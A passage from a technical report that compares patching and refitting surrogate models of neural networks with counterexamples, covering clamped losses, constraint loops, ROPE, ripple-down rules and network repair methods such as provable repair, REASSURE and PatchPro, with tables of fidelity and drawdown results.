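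| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Credit-card default | 89 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Home-equity loans | 91 | 96 | 92 | 94 |

Uniform inputs are random combinations of feature values, so many of them don't resemble any real person. The held-out records are closer to typical inputs, although Dissanayake and Dutta first balanced the two classes in the Adult Income and credit-card default data. Results also varied more with ordinary labels than with clamping. On the credit-card records, the standard deviation was 8.9 points with ordinary labels and 0.9 with clamping.

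Dissanayake and Dutta ran 54 further comparisons on three of the datasets, varying the layers of both models and the number of queries. The clamped loss lowered fidelity on uniform inputs in 12 of them, by up to 9 points, but on held-out records in only one, by one point. They also tried other ways of generating the counterfactuals. The next table shows some of the settings where clamping lowered fidelity on uniform inputs.

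| Setting | Held-out records, ordinary → clamped | Uniform inputs, ordinary → clamped |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, surrogate with one more layer than the network, 100 queries | 84 → 91 | 94 → 85 |
| Home-equity loans, surrogate with one more layer, 100 queries | 87 → 89 | 91 → 87 |
| Home-equity loans, counterfactuals from the C-CHVAE method, 200 queries | 78 → 82 | 85 → 78 |

In the last row, the counterfactuals probably break the assumption behind the loss. C-CHVAE looks for realistic inputs, which tend to lie further inside the approval region. The clamped loss lets the surrogate's boundary reach them, so the boundary can end up too far on the approval side.

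This objective suits someone who sees the network only through its explanations, such as an outside auditor or an applicant estimating their chances. In these experiments it reduced performance on unusual inputs but hardly at all on realistic ones. Someone who can query the network freely has a simpler option, which is to bisect between two inputs with different answers until they have a close pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary. An ordinary fit then has almost no room to misplace the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, for a linear network, one query is enough to recover the boundary exactly if counterfactuals are available for both answers. If they are available only for rejected inputs, which fill a share v of the space, n random queries succeed with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, or 83% for v = 0.3 and n = 5.

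The clamped loss also needs a surrogate that outputs a probability, and the theory behind it assumes that this probability changes smoothly, whereas an ordinary decision tree jumps from one answer to the other. The nearest equivalent for a tree would be to place the threshold at the counterfactual instead of halfway to the next point, though Dissanayake and Dutta didn't test this.

### Imposing constraints

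A refit can also treat a counterexample as a condition that the new model must satisfy. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse a loop of this kind for networks that have to meet a formal requirement, such as a safety rule for an aircraft controller. For a surrogate, the requirement could be that it gives the original network's answer everywhere in some region X. The problem is then

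$$\min_{g \in G}\; e_T(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) = f(x) \;\text{ for all } x \in X$$

where e_T is the error rate on typical inputs, as before. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no algorithm can list all the conditions. The loop adds them as it needs them:

1. Find the model with the lowest error, ignoring the requirement.
2. Search X for an input that breaks the requirement, and stop if there is none.
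3. Add that input as a condition.
4. Find the model with the lowest error that satisfies every condition so far, and return to step 2.

If the loop stops, the result is the best possible, because adding conditions can never lower the minimum error. A model that is best under some of the conditions and satisfies all of them is therefore also best under all of them. This argument requires an exact fit in step 4, which a greedy tree algorithm doesn't provide.

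The loop doesn't always stop. In one example that Boetius and colleagues construct, the model outputs θ − x, the output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and |θ| should be as small as possible. The answer is θ = 1. A search that returns the worst violation finds x = 1, and the loop ends after one correction. But a search that returns any violation might find 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each correction raises θ just far enough to satisfy the latest condition, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

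Even adding the worst violation each time doesn't guarantee that the process will end if the inputs are unbounded. Suppose max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) must be at least 1 for every real number x, and the objective to minimise is max(0, −θ). The solution is θ = −1, where the objective equals 1. However, setting θ to one more than the largest x found so far satisfies any finite list of conditions with an objective of 0. The next search then finds a larger x, and this repeats forever.

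Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop stops for linear regression on a bounded region with flat sides, because the worst violation always lies at a corner and there are only finitely many corners. Whether it stops for neural networks with bounded inputs was still open. In their experiments, stopping each search at the first violation worked well. This usually took more rounds than searching for the worst violation, but on the larger networks the loop finished sooner in most cases because each search was faster.

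A finite surrogate class G, such as trees of limited depth with thresholds from a fixed grid, avoids the problem. Each counterexample permanently rules out the surrogate that got it wrong. If both the search and the constrained fit are exact, the loop ends after at most |G| rounds, with either a surrogate that meets the requirement or a proof that none in G does.

A refit that must match every counterexample often has no solution. In the running example, one counterexample at 0.91 forces the threshold above 0.91. The best remaining threshold is 0.92, which lowers fidelity from 98% to 60%. The unweighted refit needed 381 counterexamples to cause the same drop. The next search may return 0.7, which the network labels 1, so the threshold would then also have to be at most 0.7. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. The user learns that the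 surrogate class is too small but gets no new surrogate.

Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 linear regression models that help look up records in a database, with a limit on the prediction error. Linear models allow an exact method, which finds a repair whenever one exists. It succeeded on 72% of the models with an error limit of 100 and on 97% with a limit of 150, so the other 28% and 3% apparently had no solution. Two earlier repair algorithms that use the counterexample loop succeeded on only 58% and 30% under the stricter limit. When the loop fails and no exact solver is available, the user therefore can't tell whether the model class contains no repair or the search missed one.

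When no surrogate in the class can meet every condition, the user can enlarge the class, drop some conditions, or add a fixed penalty to the objective for each condition the surrogate breaks. Adding penalties turns the problem back into a weighted refit, and the size of the penalty matters in the same way as the weights did.

Hard constraints are useful when the surrogate must never break a certain rule, such as never reporting a clear path where the network reports an obstacle. Typical inputs affect only the choice among surrogates that satisfy the constraints, so the objective doesn't limit how much fidelity can be lost on those inputs. It therefore makes sense to keep the list of constraints short and to measure fidelity after adding each one.

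### Minimising the worst case over shifted distributions

A surrogate can match the network perfectly on typical inputs and still rely on the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two features that are always equal. The network outputs 1 when the second feature is at least 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when the first is. They agree on 100% of these inputs, but if the features become independent and each is positive half the time, agreement drops to 50%.

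To guard against this, Lakkaraju and colleagues fit the surrogate to a whole set of distributions. A shift δ moves every input by the same amount, and Δ is the set of shifts they want to allow, in which a few features change by a limited amount. With disagreement as the loss, the objective is

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,g(x+\delta) \neq f(x+\delta)\,]$$

ROPE aims to minimise the surrogate's error under whichever shift in the inputs makes that error largest. Since this maximum is hard to compute, ROPE minimises an upper bound in which each input has its own worst shift. In effect, the fit searches for a counterexample around each typical input. Each typical input still counts only once, however many shifts the search tries, so counterexamples can't accumulate as they do in an ordinary refit.

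The bound can be loose. In the running example, suppose Δ allows shifts of up to 0.05 in either direction, and the network keeps answering 0 below x = 0 and 1 above x = 1. The threshold at 0.5 has a true worst-case error of 2%, because every shifted distribution still contains the whole band. The bound is 12%, because every input between 0.85 and 0.97 can reach the band. The threshold at 0.92 has a true worst-case error of 40% and a bound of 50%, so the fit stays at 0.5.

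The fitted threshold would move from 0.5 to 0.92 if Δ, the set of distributions, included one concentrated on the band. A threshold of 0.5 would have 100% error on that distribution, while a threshold of 0.92 would have at most 40% error on any distribution in the set. Fidelity on typical inputs would then fall to 60%, no matter how unlikely the added distribution was, so the choice of Δ matters as much as the data.

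For rule-based surrogates, ROPE replaces the full set of shifts with a random sample. It fits a *decision set*, an unordered collection of if-then rules, and counts a rule as wrong on an input if any sampled shift makes the network's answer differ from the rule's answer. But it checks whether the rule applies at the original input, not at the shifted ones. If a shift moves the input out of the rule's region, ROPE still counts an error, even when another rule would have given the right answer there. This penalises rules near the network's decision boundary even when they are correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept the approximation because it keeps the optimisation manageable.

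The ROPE experiments used a five-layer network and three sets of records: defendants released on bail, school pupils and hospital patients. Each surrogate was fitted to records from one place, such as one US state, and its fidelity was measured both there and on records from another place. The table gives the results in per cent. MUSE, an earlier method, fits decision sets only to the original data.

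| Surrogate | Bail, original | Bail, shifted | School, original | School, shifted | Health, original | Health, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75 | 59 | 66 | 51 | 79 | 61 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64 | 61 | 65 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| ROPE, several local decision sets | 82 | 77 | 73 | 71 | 84 | 78 |

The single decision set from ROPE had fidelity 1 to 11 points lower than MUSE's on the original data and 2 to 12 points higher on the shifted data. The trade was poor on the bail records, where it was 11 points lower on the original data and only 2 higher on the shifted data. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that combine local linear models, lost 8 to 15 points when the data shifted. A single linear model fitted with ROPE lost at most 2 points, but that small drop means little on the school records, where the model agreed with the network only 57% of the time before the shift.

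The version with several local decision sets did better than MUSE everywhere, but this isn't enough to support Lakkaraju and colleagues' conclusion that robustness doesn't have to reduce fidelity on the original data. They matched the number of local models to the number of top-level rules in MUSE, but they didn't fit the same local decision sets without the worst-case objective, so the improvement may come partly from the different form of surrogate. They also measured original fidelity on the data used for fitting, which tends to raise every method's score.

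The worst-case fit seems to recover the imitated model's rules better. In one test, that model was a decision set, and the surrogates learned only from shifted bail records. A single decision set from ROPE reproduced an average of 6.2 of the model's rules, compared with 4.4 for MUSE.

This objective suits someone who will use the surrogate in a place they have no data from, such as a second hospital, or who wants to know which features the network depends on. It lowers fidelity on typical inputs more when the surrogate has to be one short set of rules, and that loss brings no benefit if the inputs aren't going to change.

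## What do direct comparisons of local repair and retraining show?

A direct test would give two copies of one surrogate the same counterexamples, patch one copy, refit the other, and measure the fidelity of both on typical inputs. No published study appears to have done this for a surrogate of a neural network. The closest experiment on readable models comes from expert systems, where researchers compared rules corrected one at a time with rules an algorithm learned from scratch. Larger comparisons come from research on repairing neural networks.

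### Ripple-down rules

*Ripple-down rules* are a method of building a rule base by correcting it while people use it. Compton and Jansen gave the argument behind it in 1990, and the University of New South Wales summarises it on its web page *Ripple Down Rules*. Experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion, but they can justify one for a particular case, so a system should acquire knowledge one case at a time. A correction should never degrade what the system already does well, and corrections shouldn't get harder to make as the system grows.

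When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert adds an exception beneath it, so only inputs that satisfy the old rule can reach the new one. The system also stores the case that prompted each rule, called its *cornerstone case*. Before accepting an exception, the system lists the features that differ between the new case and the cornerstone case of the rule that gave the wrong answer. The expert must include at least one of these differences as a condition, so the cornerstone case keeps its old answer.

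In the running example, suppose the rule "if x is at least 0.5, answer 1" has the cornerstone case 0.7. To fix a counterexample at 0.91 with the label 0, the expert adds the exception "if x is at least 0.85, answer 0". The check passes, because 0.7 still gets the answer 1. But the exception also makes the surrogate wrong from 0.85 to 0.90 and from 0.92 to 1, so fidelity falls from 98% to 87%. An input at 0.95 then prompts an exception to the exception, "if x is at least 0.93, answer 1", which raises fidelity to 94%. An input at 0.87 prompts another, "if x is below 0.89, answer 1", which brings fidelity back to 98%. The surrogate now gets the whole band right, and its remaining errors lie in two strips of width 0.01 beside it.

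The method has worked with large sets of rules. PEIRS, a system that interprets pathology reports, went into routine use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800. An expert added all of them without a programmer's help. UNSW also describes a laboratory whose pathologists built more than 16,000 rules alongside their normal duties.

In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton extend the method to cases that need several conclusions at once. In this version, many stored cases can reach a new rule, and the rule must exclude all those that need a different answer. The expert picks a condition that separates the new case from one stored case, and the system drops every stored case that the condition excludes. They repeat this until no stored cases are left.

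### Patched rules and rules learned afresh

Kang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated expert, in a set-up that closely resembles correcting a surrogate. The expert was a rule base that the Induct algorithm had learned from a whole dataset. The researchers presented cases one by one to the expert and to a patched system that started out empty. When the two disagreed, the patched system added rules to match the expert. For comparison, the researchers ran Induct afresh on all the cases seen so far, including those on which the two had agreed.

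The experiments used chess positions, tic-tac-toe positions and medical cases from an early expert system called Garvan-ES1, with nine random orderings of each dataset. The last quarter of the cases served as a test set. The experiments also varied how much the expert helped. It could supply every condition from its own rule for the case, only one, or none. When it supplied none, the system picked conditions at random from the list of differences.

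When the expert gave any help, the patched rules made about as many test errors as the refitted rules. On chess, the patched rules did better at first, and the refitted rules caught up only after about 40% of the data. After many cases, the refitted rules were marginally ahead. When the conditions were random, the patched rules were clearly worse.

| | Patched rules | Rules learned afresh |
|---|---|---|
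| Test errors, few cases seen | lower on chess | higher on chess |
| Test errors, many cases seen | marginally higher | marginally lower |
| Errors on cases already seen | some, but well below the test error | none |
| Size | larger | smaller |

The table leaves out the runs with random conditions. Errors on cases already seen matter most here, because the method is supposed to preserve what the system already gets right. A new rule only has to keep the stored cases correct, and most cases that the system answers correctly are never stored, so a patch can still break some of them. In a 1995 simulation that Kang and colleagues cite, ripple-down rule bases were about as large as those from the standard C4.5 algorithm and twice as large as Induct's.

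The corrections took little work. With some help, the expert looked at an average of two to six difference lists per case, even though the experiment put all new rules at the top level, where the most stored cases reach them. The longest correction took 19 lists, using random conditions on the medical data. The multiple-conclusion version generally needed no more corrections than the original method.

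Kang and colleagues conclude that it is "perfectly adequate merely to keep patching errors with local corrections", but their evidence is weaker for surrogates. They did no statistical tests. Their simulated expert had learned from all the data, including the test cases, while the refits saw only the cases so far, which favours the patches. Most importantly, the expert gave its reasons, whereas a neural network gives only a label. The runs with random conditions are therefore the closest match to a surrogate, and they performed poorly. Someone correcting a surrogate would have to find the relevant conditions by querying the network, for example by changing one feature of the counterexample at a time and checking whether the label changes.

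### Repairing a network

For neural networks, researchers have measured how many of the known errors a repair fixed, how many similar errors it also fixed, and the drawdown. Like the retraining experiments, these repairs are only a proxy for correcting a surrogate, because the networks usually learn from true labels and have more spare capacity than a short tree.

"Retraining" also refers to two different procedures. *Fine-tuning* continues training a finished network on only, or almost only, the new errors, so in this report's terms it is a fit with a counterexample share close to 100%. Retraining on the original data plus the errors corresponds to a global refit, and few of the comparisons include it.

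In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) look for the smallest change to the weights of one layer that corrects every listed error. In a ReLU network, inputs that activate the same neurons form a *linear region*, within which the output is a linear function of the input. Changing one weight changes this function and moves the region's borders, so the effect on any given input is hard to compute.

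Sotoudeh and Thakur keep the borders between a network's linear regions fixed during repair by running two copies of the network. One keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on. The other computes the output with weights that the repair may change. The output for any fixed input then changes linearly with the weights of a single layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change to that layer that achieves the repair, or prove that none exists.

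Their small example has an output of −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. With Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ as changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The first condition requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. The second then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7, and the smallest change that satisfies it is Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 with Δ₄ = 0. The smallest repair, measured by the sum of the changes, therefore alters two weights. But a small change to the weights can still affect many answers, because it applies to every input that uses those neurons. Unlike a local patch, this repair is not limited to a particular region of inputs.

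*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that finds the linear region containing the error and adds a small *patch network* that is active almost only there. In the paper's example, the output 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 should stay between 0 and 2, but it is 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). The patch adds −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers that output to 1.7 and the region's highest output from 3 to 2.

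A second component, the support network, outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside it, because an abrupt drop at the border would make the repaired function discontinuous. Fu and Li prove that if the output falls steeply enough, the patch changes only the repaired region and its neighbours, and doesn't make a correct neighbour incorrect.

### Errors fixed, similar errors fixed, and drawdown

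Sotoudeh and Thakur first repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 93.6% accuracy on nine kinds of object, so that it would recognise photographs it usually gets wrong. The repair fixed all the listed errors, between 100 and 752 of them, with a drawdown of 1.1 to 5.3 points. Fine-tuning also fixed them all, but with a drawdown of 8.2 to 15.4 points. Fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early caused no drawdown but left at least 72% of the photographs misclassified. The repair's figures are for the layer, out of ten, that had the lowest drawdown on the same 500 or so test images, so they make the repair look somewhat better than it is. With all 752 photographs, the linear program proved that two of the layers had no repair.

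The experiment doesn't measure whether repair also fixes similar errors, because those photographs have nothing in common. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this with handwritten digits in fog. The network classified 96.5% of clean digits correctly but only 19.5% of foggy ones. Each item in the repair set was a line from a clean digit to its foggy version, and the network had to classify every point on the line correctly. Each cell in the table shows the gain in accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits, then the drawdown on 10,000 clean ones.

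| Lines repaired | Provable repair, layer 2 | Provable repair, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, faster learning rate | Fine-tuning, slower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +30.7 / 1.3 | +32.1 / 5.7 | +4.2 / 56.0 | +27.5 / 8.3 |
| 25 | +35.5 / 1.8 | +38.3 / 5.5 | +22.4 / 36.5 | +51.0 / 3.8 |
| 50 | +38.3 / 2.6 | +44.5 / 5.9 | −8.2 / 85.2 (never converged) | +55.8 / 4.7 |
| 100 | +42.9 / 2.4 | +46.0 / 5.9 | +37.7 / 31.4 | +60.0 / 3.2 |

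With ten lines, the provable repair fixed more similar errors than fine-tuning and had a lower drawdown. From 25 lines on, fine-tuning with a lower learning rate fixed more similar errors than the repair of either layer. Its drawdown was lower than that of the layer 3 repair but higher than that of the layer 2 repair. The result therefore depends on the learning rate and the layer, both of which a user could choose with held-out data. Fine-tuning may also have done well because its sample from each line included nearly clean digits, which work like typical inputs in a refit.

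The comparison was also close for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 similar errors and broke none of 5,466 previously correct answers. Fine-tuning fixed 5,250 errors but broke 650 correct answers. Cautious fine-tuning of either of the last two layers fixed all 5,466 errors and broke under 1% of the correct answers, but it got a few points in the repair set wrong.

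Fu and Li include retraining on the original data in their comparison. They took errors that a digit classifier with 98.0% accuracy made on its test set, repaired them in four ways, and measured accuracy on the same test set. The test set contains 10,000 images, so correcting 100 of them by itself raises accuracy by one percentage point. The second column shows what the network's accuracy would be if only its predictions on the corrected images changed.

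| Errors repaired | Only those images change | Patch network | Retraining with the old data | Fine-tuning | Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |

The patch network's accuracy matches the second column in every row. It fixed the listed errors and had no net effect on the other test images. Retraining did as well or slightly better. Only fine-tuning, which trains without the old data, caused large drawdowns, as the mixture argument predicts when the share of counterexamples is near 100%.

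On photographs, retraining did better than the patch in two of three cases. The network was a version of AlexNet with 83.1% accuracy, and the errors came from a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

| Errors repaired | Patch network | Retraining with the old data | Fine-tuning | Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5% | 80.1% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 82.9% | 68.5% | 80.1% |
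| 50 | 81.3% | 82.1% (fixed only 96% of the errors) | 66.9% | 68.9% |

Images have too many input dimensions for a patch in the input space, so Fu and Li started the patch network at a late layer. The patch is local in that layer's features, but photographs that look different can have similar features, so the locality guarantee no longer covers the images themselves. On average, retraining moved the most affected output by 0.43 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the patch moved it by less than 0.01.

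### Later tests of the ranking

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reran these repairs and added a new patching method, PatchPro. The errors were slightly altered digits that fooled the classifier. The next table covers 100 repaired digits at the smallest size of change. Each cell shows the percentages of listed errors and similar errors fixed, then the drawdown in points. TRADES is the adversarial training method from the section on weighting. Its running time grew with the number of repaired digits, so it probably trained on those digits alone, as fine-tuning does.

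| Method | Small dense network | Large dense network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair | 100 / 48.7 / 25.8 | 100 / 63.3 / 0.8 | 100 / 74.5 / 0.7 |
| Fu and Li's patch network | 100 / 9.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 9.6 / 0.0 | 100 / 45.7 / 0.0 |
| TRADES training | 2 / 0.0 / 86.8 | 78 / 90.0 / −0.1 | 92 / 100 / 0.2 |

Fu and Li's patches again caused no drawdown, but they fixed few similar errors, because each patch covers a single linear region and a slightly different digit often lies in another. Training fixed about ten times as many similar errors on the large dense network, with no loss of accuracy, but on the small network it reduced accuracy to about chance. Sotoudeh and Thakur had reported low drawdown for their own repair, but with larger changes to the digits, its drawdown reached 77 points on the small network and 57 on the convolutional one.

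The same paper's test on 35 collision-avoidance networks doesn't fit the common view that patches protect typical inputs but generalise less than retraining, although the digit results do. The networks broke a safety rule, and each method tried to repair 500 sampled violations. Because the inputs have no true labels, the paper measures churn, the share of 5,000 test inputs whose answer changed.

| Method | Similar errors fixed | Answers changed on test inputs |
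|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Fu and Li's patch network | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| ART, a training method | 100% | 5.2% |
| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0% |

Here the training method fixed more similar errors and changed far fewer other answers than either older repair. The 85.1% for Fu and Li's patches is surprising, because they had found almost no change on a simpler collision-avoidance network with 87 repaired regions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is the slope of the support network. The guarantee holds only when the slope is steep enough, and a gentler one would let hundreds of patches affect the areas around them. The figure also comes from a competitor's runs of the method. ART isn't reliable either, since on the altered digits it fixed at most 60% of the errors and ended up close to chance.

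On the digits, PatchPro's perfect score for similar errors follows from its design. It gives each repaired image a patch that covers every slight change to that image, and the similar errors in the test are other changes to the same images that fall within the patches' scope. For a new image, PatchPro chooses patches by the original network's answer on the unaltered version, which someone who receives only the altered image doesn't have. It resisted more than 90% of attacks on new images, but only with that answer available.

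How far a patch generalises thus depends on its scope, as it did for the toy surrogate. A patch can generalise further than a refit, as it did in the test with ten foggy lines, where there were few errors to learn from.

In the newest and widest comparison, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network fixed the most errors and improved accuracy the most. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods in a single set-up: six of these whole-network methods, two that change particular layers or add to them (one is Fu and Li's), and eight that adjust selected neurons. All the methods were less effective on larger networks.

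In the comparison by You and colleagues, no method repaired errors best while also improving accuracy and preserving fairness, robustness and previously correct answers. They measure the last of these as the share of those answers that the repair breaks. They criticise earlier work for using part of the test set for the repair, as Fu and Li did with their digits. The comparison doesn't include Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, and its whole-network methods are more elaborate than adding the inputs the model got wrong to the training data and training again, so it doesn't settle how a plain refit compares with a patch.

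### Combining patches and refits

Several schemes combine local repair with retraining. The best measured one finds errors locally and then rebuilds the whole surrogate. Gao and colleagues applied it to a tree that sorts bank customers' messages by what the customer wants. As in their other trees, a language model, the judge, answers the questions. For 542 of the tree's 553 wrong decisions on the test set, at least one answer along the path was wrong, so the error could be traced to a particular node.

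Resetting the threshold that turns the judge's scores into answers first brought accuracy to 84.83%. A review of 122 conflicts at nodes, collected from training messages, then confirmed 83 as the judge's errors. These became new training labels for the judge, and 14 ambiguous questions were reworded. Retraining the judge and rebuilding the tree brought accuracy to 86.16% and reduced the tree from 309 nodes to 223.

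The tree became smaller and more accurate, whereas piling up exceptions would do the opposite. But the judge, the questions and the tree all changed at once, and the experiment did not test patches alone or a rebuild alone. The labels were also the customers' true intents, not a network's answers.

None of these studies measured the obvious combination of patching immediately and refitting at intervals. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest it could help, since patches did well early on and refits later gave smaller rule bases and slightly fewer errors. The refit would still need typical inputs as well as the patched cases.

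A user could also keep the patches as a fixed layer and refit only the surrogate underneath. This works if the refit leaves out the inputs the patches cover. Suppose the toy surrogate keeps the exception from 0.90 to 0.92, and a search has returned 1,000 counterexamples from that band. If they stay in the fitting data, the threshold still moves to 0.92, and fidelity is 60% despite the patch. If the refit leaves out every input in the band, the remaining 980 typical inputs put the threshold at 0.5, and the patched surrogate matches the network everywhere.

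Whether a patch stays correct after a refit also depends on its type. An exception rule replaces the old answer, so it stays correct however the model beneath it changes. A correction added to the old output is correct only for that output. Fu and Li's patch networks add corrections, as does a method in *LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025). In that method, a language model reads the rules of a trained set of trees and writes a refined rule. For inputs that reach a given leaf of that rule, the method adds a correction to the trees' combined output, in the direction that reduces error on the training data. Refitting the trees would mean recomputing these corrections, because the errors they fix might no longer exist.

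Finally, a counterexample can guide the choice of new fitting data without being added to the data itself. Two of the methods that You and colleagues tested do something similar with networks. HUDD groups the failures by cause and retrains on other inputs that resemble each group, while HybridRepair has people label new data where the training data are sparse. Both belong to the group of methods that did best, though that result doesn't distinguish them from the rest of the group.

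For the toy surrogate, a counterexample at 0.91 would point to the leaf for x ≥ 0.5. The band makes up 4% of that leaf, so 1,250 fresh typical inputs from the leaf would include about 50 from the band, enough for an exact split even with a minimum leaf size of 50. The counterexample share would stay at zero no matter how many counterexamples the search returned. But fresh inputs would almost certainly miss a much rarer band, and only a patch could correct the error there.
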